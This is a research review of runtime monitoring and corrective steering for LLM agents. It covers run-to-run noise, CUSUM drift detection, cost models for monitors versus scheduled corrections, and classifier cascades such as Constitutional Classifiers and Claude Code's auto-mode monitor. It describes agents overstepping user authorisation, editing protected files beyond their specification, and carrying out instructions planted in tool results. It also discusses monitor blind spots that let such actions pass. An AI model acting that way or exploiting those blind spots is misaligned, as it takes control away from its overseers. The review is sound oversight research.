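An agent can succeed at a task and then fail when it repeats the task under the same conditions. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* reports that 12% to 20% of coding tasks, depending on the model, changed outcome between two runs with no intervention. Anyone who compares one corrected run with one uncorrected run will therefore count such changes as recoveries or disruptions caused by the correction.

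The HotPotQA figures suggest the problem is serious. Choosing the better of two complete runs would raise Qwen-3-8B's success from 57% to 68%. If both were ordinary runs, about 11% of questions failed the first time and succeeded the second, and about as many did the reverse. Rollback recovered 7.7% of questions and disrupted 10%, and chance alone could produce similar counts. Chance affects both counts about equally, so the net change in success is still meaningful, and MiniMax-M2.1's loss is much too large to be chance. But for the other two agents, the separate values of $r$ and $d$ are weak evidence of what corrections do.

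Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this noise in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*. They ran Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld, copied each run at a chosen point, and continued both copies with the model always choosing its most likely next token. The only difference was an extra `look` command that the harness inserted in one copy, which gave the agent a correct, up-to-date description of its surroundings.

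This harmless-looking correction made the agent fail six of 93 tasks it would otherwise have completed. In a second set of 100 tasks, which included some the agent would have failed anyway, the average effect was zero, so it isn't clear how common such harm is. When the harness had first shown the agent an outdated description, the same correction rescued 17 of 106 runs and caused 10 others to fail.

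In a separate test with outdated descriptions, the researchers ran the command but hid its result. This still achieved eight of the full command's ten rescues. Much of the benefit, and perhaps of the harm, therefore seems to come from pushing the agent onto a different path, whatever the message contains.

### What the message says

The content of a correction matters a great deal on coding tasks. In *RIPPLE*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) saved 800 points at which a coding agent had made a recoverable mistake. They restarted the agent from these points with the same files, remaining budget and random seed, changed only the message, and measured recovery over the next eight turns.

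| Message | Recovered | Previously passing tests that now failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 6.8% |
| Generic criticism of the same length | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Specific diagnosis and a direction | 62.9% | 2.4% |
| The same specific message, five turns later | 46.0% | 8.5% |
| Fluent advice in the wrong direction | 25.6% | 18.9% |

A message with only the direction kept about two-thirds of the specific message's benefit, and one with only the evidence kept about a fifth. This agent had been trained to write such criticism and act on it, so an agent without that training might benefit less from the same messages.

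The warnings in Vasudev and colleagues' main experiment resemble the generic row. They also tested what they call contextual feedback, but the template in their appendix contains only the predicted chance of failure and an instruction to stop and think more carefully. With this feedback, success on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0% for Qwen-3-8B and fell from 36.7% to 24.7% for MiniMax-M2.1. These results show that detecting likely failure isn't enough, but they provide little evidence about advice that identifies the fault.

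Good advice can help even on a fixed schedule. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had small critics advise coding agents every 5 or 10 steps, in runs of up to 150 steps. GPT-OSS-120B solved 20.4% of the tasks alone, 16.8% with an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, and 34.8% with a trained critic of the same size. Trained critics raised the solve rates of six agents by 5.6 to 16 percentage points. All six agents failed at least 78% of the tasks alone, and the condition for a net benefit is easiest to meet when failure rates are high.

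Correcting only when the evidence is nearly certain also reduces disruption. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used exact checks, such as recomputing the agent's stated total from its tool results. When a check failed, the harness returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step with a message naming the failed check. This recovered 45% of 55 failed runs, compared with 16% for the same rollback without the message. The checks flagged no correct run, so the repairs disrupted none, and success over all 120 runs rose from 52% to 73%. With $d=0$, any recovery is a net gain, however good the agent already is.

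LivePlan had few regressions, which suggests that specific advice may do little harm even when a rule is too vague for such checks. Wink's recovery rates can't confirm this because they lack a comparison group.

### Correct at once or wait?

Every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues analysed on HotPotQA came from an intervention in the first two steps of a run where the agent would otherwise have answered correctly straight away. They recommend against correcting that early. This partly reflects how short the tasks are, since interrupting an agent that already has the answer can only hurt it. On ALFWorld, allowing only late interventions removed the benefit for Qwen-3-8B. Success was 4.3% with rollback and 5.8% with warnings, against 5.8% with no corrections. A ban on early corrections would do the shop agent little harm, because its first steps mostly read files, but it would be a poor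 rule for an agent whose second step might delete something.

A better reason to wait is that agents fix many of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,202 errors by agents operating a computer. The agents recovered from 54.8% of them without help, in a median of two steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%, so waiting may suit newer models better. On a separate set of web tasks, agents recovered from only 32.8% of errors.

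Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that delaying specific advice by five turns removed nearly three-quarters of its benefit. Part of that loss may be an artefact, because if the eight turns were counted from the original restart, the delayed message had only three turns to take effect. The two findings are compatible either way, since waiting avoids needless interruptions when the agent is about to fix the problem but wastes time when it isn't. Duan and colleagues' best method identified 59% to 75% of the errors that would persist, depending on the model, but they did not test whether acting on these predictions helps.

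Xiao and colleagues did test a trigger of this kind. It estimates the chance of success without a correction, $p_0$, and with one, $p_1$, and calculates

$$u=(1-p_0)\,p_1-\lambda\,p_0\,(1-p_1),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much worse a disruption is than a missed recovery. With $\lambda=1$, this is simply $p_1-p_0$. Suppose that $p_0=0.7$ and $p_1=0.8$. Then $u$ is 0.10 with $\lambda=1$ but −0.04 with $\lambda=2$, so the more cautious setting leaves the agent alone even though a correction would raise its expected success.

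With $\lambda=2$ and some further conditions, the trigger raised success from 70.3% to 73.3% over 300 runs, with 11 rescues and 2 harms. A simpler trigger, which fired about as often but checked only whether the agent had received a faulty observation, raised success by 2 percentage points, with 6 rescues and no harms. The difference could easily be chance, so this test doesn't establish that predicting a correction's benefit works better than detecting the problem, though predicting the benefit is a sensible aim.

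### When lost task success is worth it

All these experiments measured whether the agent completed its task, not whether it obeyed its specification. If the shop agent edits the script in `migrations/`, finishes the job and passes every test, the run counts as a success. If a correction stops the edit and the agent ends by asking the user what to do, the run counts as a disruption, even though the correction did what the user would want.

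An operator can compare the two kinds of harm by deciding how bad a breach is. Let one breach cost as much as $L$ lost tasks. A correction is worthwhile if

$$L\times(\text{fall in breach rate})>\text{fall in success rate}.$$

If corrections reduce breaches from 5% of runs to 1% but also lower task success by 26 points, they are worthwhile only if a breach is more than 6.5 times as harmful as a failed task ($L > 6.5$). Damage to a shop's live database could easily be that harmful, but skipping one test after a trivial edit could not.

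A correction that lowers task success may also fail to prevent breaches. Vasudev and colleagues trained their critic on final task outcomes, so its training didn't teach it to flag successful runs that broke a rule. Blocking can also stop permitted actions. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specific feedback reduced these false blocks to 2.9%, less than a third of the rate with generic feedback.

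A correction made after a breach may also come too late. In Xu and colleagues' study, when the cause was clear, the trained agent's solve rate was 20.4 points higher than the untrained agent's if the files could still be repaired within the remaining budget, but only 5.8 points higher if they could not.

### Testing corrections before deployment

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each run with and without corrections. The operator uses the results to estimate $p$, $r$ and $d$, and turns corrections on only if $p$ is well above the threshold. Vasudev and colleagues warn that rates measured on one kind of task, such as answering questions, probably won't apply to another, such as coding.

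A pilot can catch a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's, but it is too small to detect modest effects. If an agent fails 10% of its tasks, a 50-task pilot provides only about five failures for estimating the recovery rate. Even the ALFWorld pilot had few successes to disrupt. Its percentages match 16 successes in 150 runs, and nine of those successes became failures with corrections.

A more efficient pilot would save the state of a run whenever the monitor fires, then continue several copies with the correction and several without it. Runs in which the monitor never fires don't need a second version, because the correction wouldn't have changed them. On the shop task, each copy would need its own files and a test database, and the operator would count edits to `migrations/` separately from unfinished work.

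## When does a monitor pay for itself?

A monitor uses resources at every step, and its false alarms interrupt agents that are following their instructions. These interruptions can make the agents fail. Scheduled interventions need no monitor, but they also interrupt agents that are following their instructions. Whether a monitor is better than a schedule depends mainly on how often agents start to drift, how quickly the monitor detects the drift, and how often the monitor is wrong.

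### False alarms over a long run

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags only 1% of good steps. If it checks all 200 steps of the shop task and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.99^{200}$, or 87%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one good step in 3,900.

Errors within one run are rarely independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that the chance of a false alarm somewhere in a run can then be as low as the rate for a single check, or as high as that rate times the number of checks. An operator therefore has to measure the false alarm rate per run, because it can't be calculated from the rate per check alone.

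The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common drift is. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of drifted steps and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If one step in 20 has drifted, 83% of its alarms are correct. That share falls to 48% if one step in 100 has drifted, and to 8% if one in 1,000 has. If a correction is as likely to derail a good run as to rescue a bad one, acting on these alarms helps in the first case and does net harm in the other two.

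Choosing a threshold that keeps false alarms low is also difficult. Gao tested monitors that predict whether an agent will carry out an instruction planted in a tool result. One probe had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. Two other monitors had thresholds meant to allow at most 10%, but on new tasks they raised false alarms in 19% and 20% of cases. A case here covered up to ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case.

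According to Gao, an operator also needs at least 59 independent clean runs to be 95% confident that a threshold will trigger in at most 5% of clean runs, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. For a limit of 1%, the same formula gives 299 runs. The 200 steps of a single run don't count as 200 independent examples.

### Accumulating evidence

A monitor can reduce false alarms by combining evidence from several steps. Walter Shewhart's control charts for factories raise an alarm when the latest measurement falls outside fixed limits, regardless of earlier ones. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence over time instead, a method now called CUSUM (cumulative sum). *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) reviews the theory that developed from this work.

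CUSUM needs two probability distributions for the observations, $f_0$ for normal behaviour and $f_1$ for drift. After each observation $x_n$, it updates a running sum:

$$W_n=\max\left(0,\;W_{n-1}+\ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right),\qquad W_0=0.$$

The alarm goes off when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$.

Suppose the shop agent normally leaves 10% of its edits untested, for good reasons, and leaves 50% untested once it has drifted. An untested edit is five times as likely under drift, so it adds $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. A tested edit is only 0.5/0.9 times as likely, so it subtracts about 0.6. With a threshold of 4, nine edits might go like this:

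| Edit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Running sum | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

The single skipped test at edit 2 has no lasting effect, while three skips in four edits set off the alarm. The sum can't go below zero. Without this floor, 50 edits of normal behaviour would bring it to about −18, and a drifted agent would then make about 36 edits before the sum returned to zero.

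A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. With threshold $b$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $e^b$ observations, and the average delay is roughly $b/D(f_1\|f_0)$, where $D(f_1\|f_0)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here 0.51. At a threshold of 4, the average time to a false alarm is at least about 55 edits, and the delay is about 8 edits. Raising the threshold to 6.9 increases that minimum to about 1,000 edits and the delay to only about 14. If the observations are independent and both distributions are known, no other rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay.

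The method works much less well when the drift is milder than the operator assumed. In this example, the sum tends to rise only if the agent skips more than 27% of its tests. If a drifted agent skips 20%, the sum tends to fall and reaches the threshold only through a chance run of skips. With the higher threshold, the average delay is then well over 100 edits. *Many Steps into One* (2026) shows that in such cases the delay grows as a power of the allowed time between false alarms, rather than as its logarithm.

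Small changes also take a long time to detect, even when the assumptions are right. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, the average of a noisy signal shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, and an optimal method takes about 500 observations to detect the shift, by which time the shop task would be over.

### Detection delay in practice

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied CUSUM to a language model's output to find the token at which the model starts making things up. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens on average, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector took 11.5 tokens when it caught a hallucination, but it caught only 24% of them. If each miss counts as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the detectors' average delays were between 56 and 66 tokens, so an operator who left out the misses would underestimate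 the delay by a factor of about five.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three older or smaller models for drift over longer conversations. The models kept track of things like budgets and warehouse stock for 100 turns, and at each turn answered a question that had one exact answer. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Measures that don't require the right answers gave no reliable early warning of this drop. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, the text similarity between repeated samples of the same reply rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement between its sampled answers did fall, from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was gone. Accuracy also began falling at turn 1, so there was no normal period to use as a baseline.

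Even a monitor given a correct-or-incorrect label for each answer needs a lot of data. In Şenol's simulations, a detector run on one conversation had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points. Pooling six conversations reduced the required fall to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. Pooling doesn't show which of several shop agents to correct, but if it shows that they generally start skipping tests around step 60, the operator can schedule a reminder for all of them shortly before then.

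An agent's normal behaviour also changes as its work progresses. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in how a system behaves given what has already happened. On the shop task, a monitor would track how often the agent runs tests after an edit rather than overall, because the agent runs few tests while it is still reading the code.

### Pricing inspections, errors and delay

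The same threshold can be sensible for one task and wasteful for another because the costs of false alarms and delays vary. Factories face the same problem. In 1956 the statistician Acheson Duncan proposed choosing a control chart's settings to get the best long-run economic result, an approach now called economic design. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi, 2017) sets out the version that later work made standard. This version adds up the costs of sampling, investigating false alarms, producing bad output before detection, and finding and repairing the fault.

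The same method works for an agent. Suppose drift starts suddenly, with probability $\lambda$ at each step, and costs $L$ per step until something corrects it. Each correction costs $K$, whether or not the agent had drifted. A monitor costs $m$ per step, raises a false alarm on a fraction $f$ of steps without drift, and detects drift after $D$ steps on average.

One cycle runs from the moment the agent is back on its specification to the moment the next drift has been corrected. It lasts $1/\lambda+D$ steps on average. Over that time the operator pays $LD$ for the drift, $K$ for correcting it, and $Kf/\lambda$ for false alarms, plus $m$ at every step. The average cost per step is therefore

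$$m+\frac{K+Kf/\lambda+LD}{1/\lambda+D}\;\approx\;m+K(\lambda+f)+\lambda LD,$$

where the approximation holds if drift is rare enough that $\lambda D$ is small.

A schedule that corrects the agent every $h$ steps pays $K/h$ per step for corrections. Drift starts about $\lambda h$ times per interval and lasts $h/2$ steps on average until the next correction, so the total cost per step is

$$\frac Kh+\frac{\lambda Lh}{2}.$$

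A longer interval saves on corrections but allows more drift. The cost is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

$$h=\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\lambda L}},\qquad\text{where it comes to }\sqrt{2K\lambda L}.$$

For example, suppose drift starts once in 100 steps ($\lambda=0.01$), each drifted step costs 1, and a correction costs 2. The best schedule then corrects every 20 steps. The table compares this schedule with a good monitor ($m=0.02$, $f=0.01$, $D=3$) and a poor one ($m=0.05$, $f=0.05$, $D=5$).

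| Cost per step | Monitoring | Corrections | Drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, every 20 steps | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Good monitor | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Poor monitor | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The good monitor costs less than half as much as the schedule. The poor monitor halves the cost of drift but still costs more than the schedule overall, because five of every six corrections it triggers are unnecessary. The factor-of-three result in control theory is a different comparison, because it applies when both policies make the same number of corrections and it ignores the cost of monitoring. Here the schedule makes a correction every 20 steps, and the good monitor triggers one about every 50.

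### What changes the answer

Under these formulas, even a perfect monitor, with no false alarms and no delay, would still have to correct real drift at a cost of 0.02 per step, so it would beat the schedule only if it cost less than 0.18 per step to run. If a drifted step costs \$1 to put right, that limit is \$0.18 per step. This rules out a judge that rereads the shop agent's whole trajectory every five steps at full price, which costs about \$0.25 per step. A judge that reads only the latest five steps costs about \$0.012 per step, so it could be worthwhile if it is accurate enough.

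A schedule gains an advantage as drift becomes rarer, because the operator can lengthen the interval between corrections, while a monitor still has to run at every step and still raises false alarms. With the costs above, the good monitor costs more than the best schedule in long runs if drift starts less often than about once in 2,200 steps. If drift starts once in 10,000 steps, the monitor costs 0.04 per step and the best schedule 0.02. In a 200-step run, making no corrections would cost even less, about 0.01 per step. Duncan's model assumes that production goes on indefinitely. *A general model for the optimal economic design of X¯ charts* (Del Castillo and Montgomery, 1996) extended it to runs of limited length.

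Bad estimates also add little to the cost of a schedule. If the true rate of drift is four times what the operator assumed, the chosen interval is twice as long as it should be, but the cost is only 25% higher than with the best interval. A monitor's cost is less predictable. If the good monitor's false-alarm rate turned out to be 7% instead of 1%, it would cost 0.21 per step, which is more than the schedule.

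If a monitor checks only every few steps, its designer must also choose the interval between checks. *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012) finds that the best interval between inspections grows as inspections become more expensive. For a judge, a longer interval lowers $m$ and raises $D$.

All these figures depend on several assumptions:

- Every correction works, and works at once.
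- Drift is equally likely to start at any step and never ends without a correction.
- Each drifted step does the same damage, so neither formula fits an edit to `migrations/`.
- A correction costs the same whether it comes from a clock or a monitor. The cost $K$ has to include the chance that a correction derails a good run, which may be its largest part.
- The monitor eventually detects all drift.

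Dropping the first assumption raises both costs. If half of all corrections fail at random and the good monitor detects the continuing drift three steps later, its cost rises from 0.09 to 0.14. The best schedule then corrects every 12 steps and has a cost of 0.35.

The formula for a monitor also becomes less accurate for methods like CUSUM, which carry evidence from one step to the next. Their delay depends on how much evidence they had accumulated when the drift began, and an average measured from a fresh start leaves this out. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi compared the standard formula with simulations of moving-average charts and found errors of up to 20%. They say CUSUM has the same problem and recommend simulation instead. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) nevertheless builds on the standard formula. For an agent, the cost estimates are probably off by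 much more than 20%, but an operator can avoid the formula's error by measuring $D$ and $f$ on recorded runs.

### Drift that the monitor misses

A monitor can miss drift by chance or because it has a blind spot. If it has a one-in-four chance of detecting drift at each step, independently of earlier steps, it will eventually detect it, and the misses only add to the delay $D$. A blind spot is more serious because the monitor will never detect some kinds of drift.

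Suppose the good monitor can never detect a share $q$ of drift. In a 200-step run, undetected drift lasts about 100 steps on average. With $q=0.1$, the monitor's cost rises from 0.09 to about 0.18 per step, close to the schedule's cost.

The operator can limit this loss by adding infrequent scheduled corrections, every $H$ steps, whatever the monitor reports. These add

$$\frac KH+\frac{q\lambda LH}{2}$$

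to the cost per step, which is lowest at $H=\sqrt{2K/(q\lambda L)}$. With $q=0.1$, the best interval is 63 steps, about three times as long as without a monitor. The combined policy costs 0.15 per step, less than either the monitor or the schedule alone. It also guarantees that no undetected drift lasts longer than 63 steps, provided that the scheduled correction works on drift the monitor can't see. A restatement of the rules may not. If the agent has misread a rule in the same way as the judge, the operator would do better to schedule a different kind of check, such as comparing `migrations/` with its original state.

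Operators rarely know $q$, because they don't see the drift their monitor misses. They can estimate it by having people read a random sample of runs with no alarm, or by planting known faults in good runs, as Mohammadi did to test judges.

### Cascades

An operator can also make monitoring cheaper by running two monitors in sequence. A cheap one checks everything, and an expensive one checks only what the first flags. If they cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per check and the first passes on a share $e$ of steps, then

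$$m=c_1+e\,c_2.$$

Suppose the poor monitor from the table runs only on steps flagged by a simple rule, which costs 0.002 per step and flags 10% of steps. The monitoring cost falls from 0.05 to 0.007. If the rule's false alarms are independent of the monitor's, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the total cost falls from 0.22 to about 0.09, as low as the good monitor's. However, the combination misses more drift than the monitor alone, because the monitor never checks the steps that the rule fails to flag.

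Kramár and colleagues trace cascades to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, whose first layer used little compute and rejected most of the candidates. The best public figures on cascades for language models come from systems that detect misuse, such as requests for help with weapons, rather than drift. Anthropic's first such system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on real conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

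*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared an updated version of that system with three successors. Compute figures are relative to the earlier design.

| System | Compute | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks of input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One model checks input and output together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small model first, larger model for about 10% of traffic | 27.8% | 0.036% |
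| Probe first, larger model for about 5.5% of traffic | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The small model cost about a third as much as the larger one, so the cascade that used it cost $0.33+0.10=0.43$ of the larger model's price. A probe costs almost nothing, so with a probe in its place, nearly all the cost comes from the 5.5% of traffic passed on. The last saving is therefore about eightfold.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original's 0.38%, but in their own comparison the updated version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, and two of its successors refused slightly less than the final system. The false-alarm rates can be no higher than these figures, since some of the refused queries may have been real misuse. Even if a monitor wrongly flagged only 0.05% of steps, independently, about one in ten 200-step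 runs would have at least one false alarm.

For agents, *StepShield* (2026) describes a cascade that checks each step for harmful actions. Fixed rules settled 74.2% of the steps, and a small language model judged the rest at \$0.0003 each, which saved about three-quarters of the judge's cost. Judging all 200 steps of the shop task would cost 6 cents, so the saving matters mainly to an operator with a great many agents. Time may matter more, since *MCAIR* (2026) reports that scoring a probe took 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds, while a call to a judge took 1 to 3 seconds. Waiting for a judge at each of 200 steps would add between 3 and 10 minutes to the run.

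The closest match to a drift monitor is the one in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which blocks actions that go beyond what the user authorised. Rules let through harmless actions, such as reading a file. A language model then gives a quick yes or no on each remaining action. If it would block the action, it checks again with written reasoning. Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real tool calls and 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

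| | Good actions blocked | Overstepping allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 cases, the true share of dangerous actions allowed could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If one action in 1,000 oversteps, about 17% of blocks would be correct with the second check added, compared with about 1% for the quick check alone.

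Most of the blocks could therefore be false alarms, but the agent gets each refusal as a tool result and usually finds another way, so a false alarm typically adds only one retry. If the monitor checked 200 actions in a run, it would wrongly block about 0.8 of them on average. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and prompts the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

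Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the share of blocked actions did not change with session length. This is weak evidence that drift is equally likely at any step, because a steady rate of false alarms would hide a change in the much rarer real cases.

This cascade would also miss the edit to `migrations/`. Its rules allow any edit to a file inside the project without calling the model, because the user can review and reverse such edits later. The harness would call the model only if the agent later tried to run the script, for example against the live database, after the edit had already been made. An operator who wants edits to that folder checked would have to add a rule for it.

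## What happened when schedules and triggers were compared directly?

Control theory and the cost formulas both favour a trigger when drift is irregular and the monitor is good. Two experiments from August and September 2026 tested this on language models, and their results seem to conflict. When models played students in a conversation, it made little difference whether corrections came on a schedule or in response to drift. But software-repair agents solved more tasks when a monitor triggered the advice than when they received it every five steps. Neither experiment fully isolates the effect of timing, because its conditions also differed in other ways.

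### Simulated students over 28 turns

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes 1,200 conversations in which one language model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and another played a friend hearing about the student's school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 35B played the student, with a prompt that described either frequent or occasional symptoms, such as misplacing things and interrupting people. The conversations involved no tools.

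After every four turns, the same four models acted as judges and rated those turns on 18 items from a clinical ADHD questionnaire, each from 0 to 3, without seeing the student's prompt. The total score, from 0 to 54, was the sum of the judges' average ratings for each item. Without any correction, it fell from 27.5 at the first check to 7.6 at the seventh and last check. The judges agreed closely with one another, but part of the fall may not be drift, because they saw only four turns at a time. A student who had already described losing some homework could score lower just by moving on to another subject.

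The researchers tested two fixed messages, each both on a schedule and with a trigger. One message repeated the whole persona description, and the other was a two-sentence reminder to follow it. Scheduled messages came after turns 8, 16 and 24. Triggered messages could come after any check from turn 8 to turn 24, up to five times. In another condition, always triggered, a monitor model compared the latest ratings with the first ones, item by item, and wrote a new instruction of two to four sentences. Every message reached only the student's model, and only for its next reply.

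In this table, the rate of decline covers the second check onwards, because no message could have had an effect before then.

| Correction | Median number of messages | First → last score | Points lost per check | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.5 → 7.6 | 2.39 | – |
| Reminder, scheduled | 3 | 26.9 → 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Reminder, triggered | 5 | 26.6 → 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
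| Full persona, scheduled | 3 | 26.3 → 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Full persona, triggered | 4 | 26.2 → 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, triggered | 3 | 26.6 → 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

Averaged over the two fixed messages, the slope under the schedule minus the slope under the trigger was −0.11 points per check (95% interval −0.29 to 0.08). A negative difference means the trigger did better, so the trigger may have helped slightly more than the schedule, or no more than it. Even the largest advantage for the trigger within the interval, 0.29 points per check, is only about an eighth of the rate at which uncorrected students declined, so a large overall advantage is unlikely, at least for this trigger.

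### Why the trigger behaved like a schedule

Let $S_1$ be a conversation's score at the first check and $S_k$ its score at check $k$. The trigger fired when

$$|S_k-S_1|\ge\theta,$$

with $\theta=4.31$ for frequent symptoms and $4.36$ for occasional ones. The researchers based these thresholds on how much first-check scores varied between uncorrected conversations. For each model they took the standard deviation, then averaged the four.

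The fitted slopes imply that uncorrected students lost about 8 of their 20 points between the first check and the second, before any message could arrive. A typical conversation had therefore crossed this threshold by the first opportunity to send a reminder. The fixed messages slowed the later decline but rarely won back the lost points, so the trigger kept firing. For example, if a student's score falls from 27 to 19 between the first two checks and the reminder then holds it at 19, the student is still 8 points from the starting score, and the trigger fires again. More than half of the conversations with triggered reminders received all five possible messages, so the result was close to a fixed schedule, even though the monitoring required ratings from four judges at every check.

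The trigger also sent more messages than the schedule, a median of four or five compared with three, so any benefit from the extra messages would make the trigger's timing look better than it was. In a follow-up, the researchers scheduled a message after every check from turn 8 to turn 24, five in all. The last score was 12.2 with the reminder and 13.6 with the full persona, slightly higher than the 10.6 and 12.9 under the trigger. But the follow-up was a separate run of 200 conversations for each type of message, and the researchers reported only descriptive comparisons, so the differences could be due to chance.

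The trigger did significantly better than the schedule at the fourth and sixth checks, the two that followed a gap in the schedule. When students received the full persona on a schedule, their scores rose on average by 0.8 points over the four turns after a message and fell by 5.2 points over four turns without one, although the second figure includes the steep drop at the start. The trigger's advantage at those two checks could therefore come simply from sending messages more often.

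### The instruction written for the deviation

The specific instruction had a much larger effect than any difference in timing. If the ratings for distractibility had dropped, for example, the monitor could instruct the student's model to lose track of what it was saying while describing the group work. From the third check onwards, students who received the specific instruction scored higher than those who received either fixed message from the same trigger, and their scores declined more slowly at both symptom levels.

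The experiment didn't include a scheduled version of this instruction. A harness could have sent one after turns 8, 16 and 24, based on the same ratings, and it might have worked just as well. The instruction also used the recent conversation, the item ratings and an additional model's judgement, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

The 87% may also overstate the benefit, because the monitor based its instructions on the same 18 items that produced the final score. An instruction to mention fidgeting will probably raise the rating for fidgeting, even if the student is no more convincing overall. The monitor's target was the student's own ratings at the first check rather than the persona description, so a student who started too mild would stay too mild.

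The smaller number of messages, a median of three, also can't be credited to the trigger's timing, because the content of the messages affected how often the trigger fired. A correction that works brings the score back within the threshold, and the trigger does not fire while the score is there.

### LivePlan against an advisor on a timer

LivePlan, described in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, works on real code. Its monitor examines each action after the agent proposes it but before the harness carries it out. The monitor keeps a graph of the agent's actions, in which repeated actions form loops, and records each step's phase, such as finding the fault, reproducing it, editing the code or testing the fix. Its rules fire when the agent keeps looping, stays in one phase for more than seven steps, or tries to submit an untested fix.

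Each rule has a short fixed message. If at least five steps have passed since the last call to the advisor (a stronger model), the advisor receives the bug report, the recent steps and the fixed message, and recommends what to do next. Otherwise the agent gets only the fixed message. If the agent is looping or skipping a phase, the harness also refuses the action, up to five times in a row.

The researchers compared LivePlan with a version that had no monitor and called the same advisor every five steps, and with another that kept the monitor but sent only the fixed messages. All three worked on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of real problems reported in large software projects. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved.

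| Agent | No help | Fixed messages, triggered | Advisor every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

The percentages for the three kinds of help are consistent with a total of 264 tasks, so LivePlan solved 14, 6 and 9 more tasks than the timed advisor with the three agents. These agents are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and LivePlan's gain over no help was smallest for the strongest of the three.

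Some of LivePlan's rules also enforce the agent's instructions, which tell it to find, reproduce, fix and test in that order. The share of finished runs that contained a loop or a skipped phase fell from 56% without help to 34% with LivePlan. The paper does not report this figure for the timed advisor.

### Rescued and broken runs

The researchers also compared each method with a run without help, counting the failing tasks it rescued and the successful ones it broke. Each pair of figures shows the timed advisor first and LivePlan second.

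| Agent | Rescued | Broken | Advisor calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35 → 33 | 16 → 2 | 3.25 → 2.33 | \$0.12 → \$0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 → 38 | 11 → 2 | 7.37 → 2.99 | \$0.84 → \$1.04 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22 → 21 | 17 → 7 | 7.38 → 1.47 | \$0.32 → \$0.24 |

In total, the timed advisor rescued 99 tasks and broke 44, while LivePlan rescued 92 and broke 11. LivePlan's lead therefore came entirely from breaking fewer successful runs.

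Many of the 44 runs that succeeded at first but failed with timed advice might have failed in any rerun. The researchers' percentages imply that a second run without help lost roughly 30 to 45 of the first run's successes across the three agents. The timed advisor's 44 is at the upper end of that range, so it isn't clear that the advice did any net damage.

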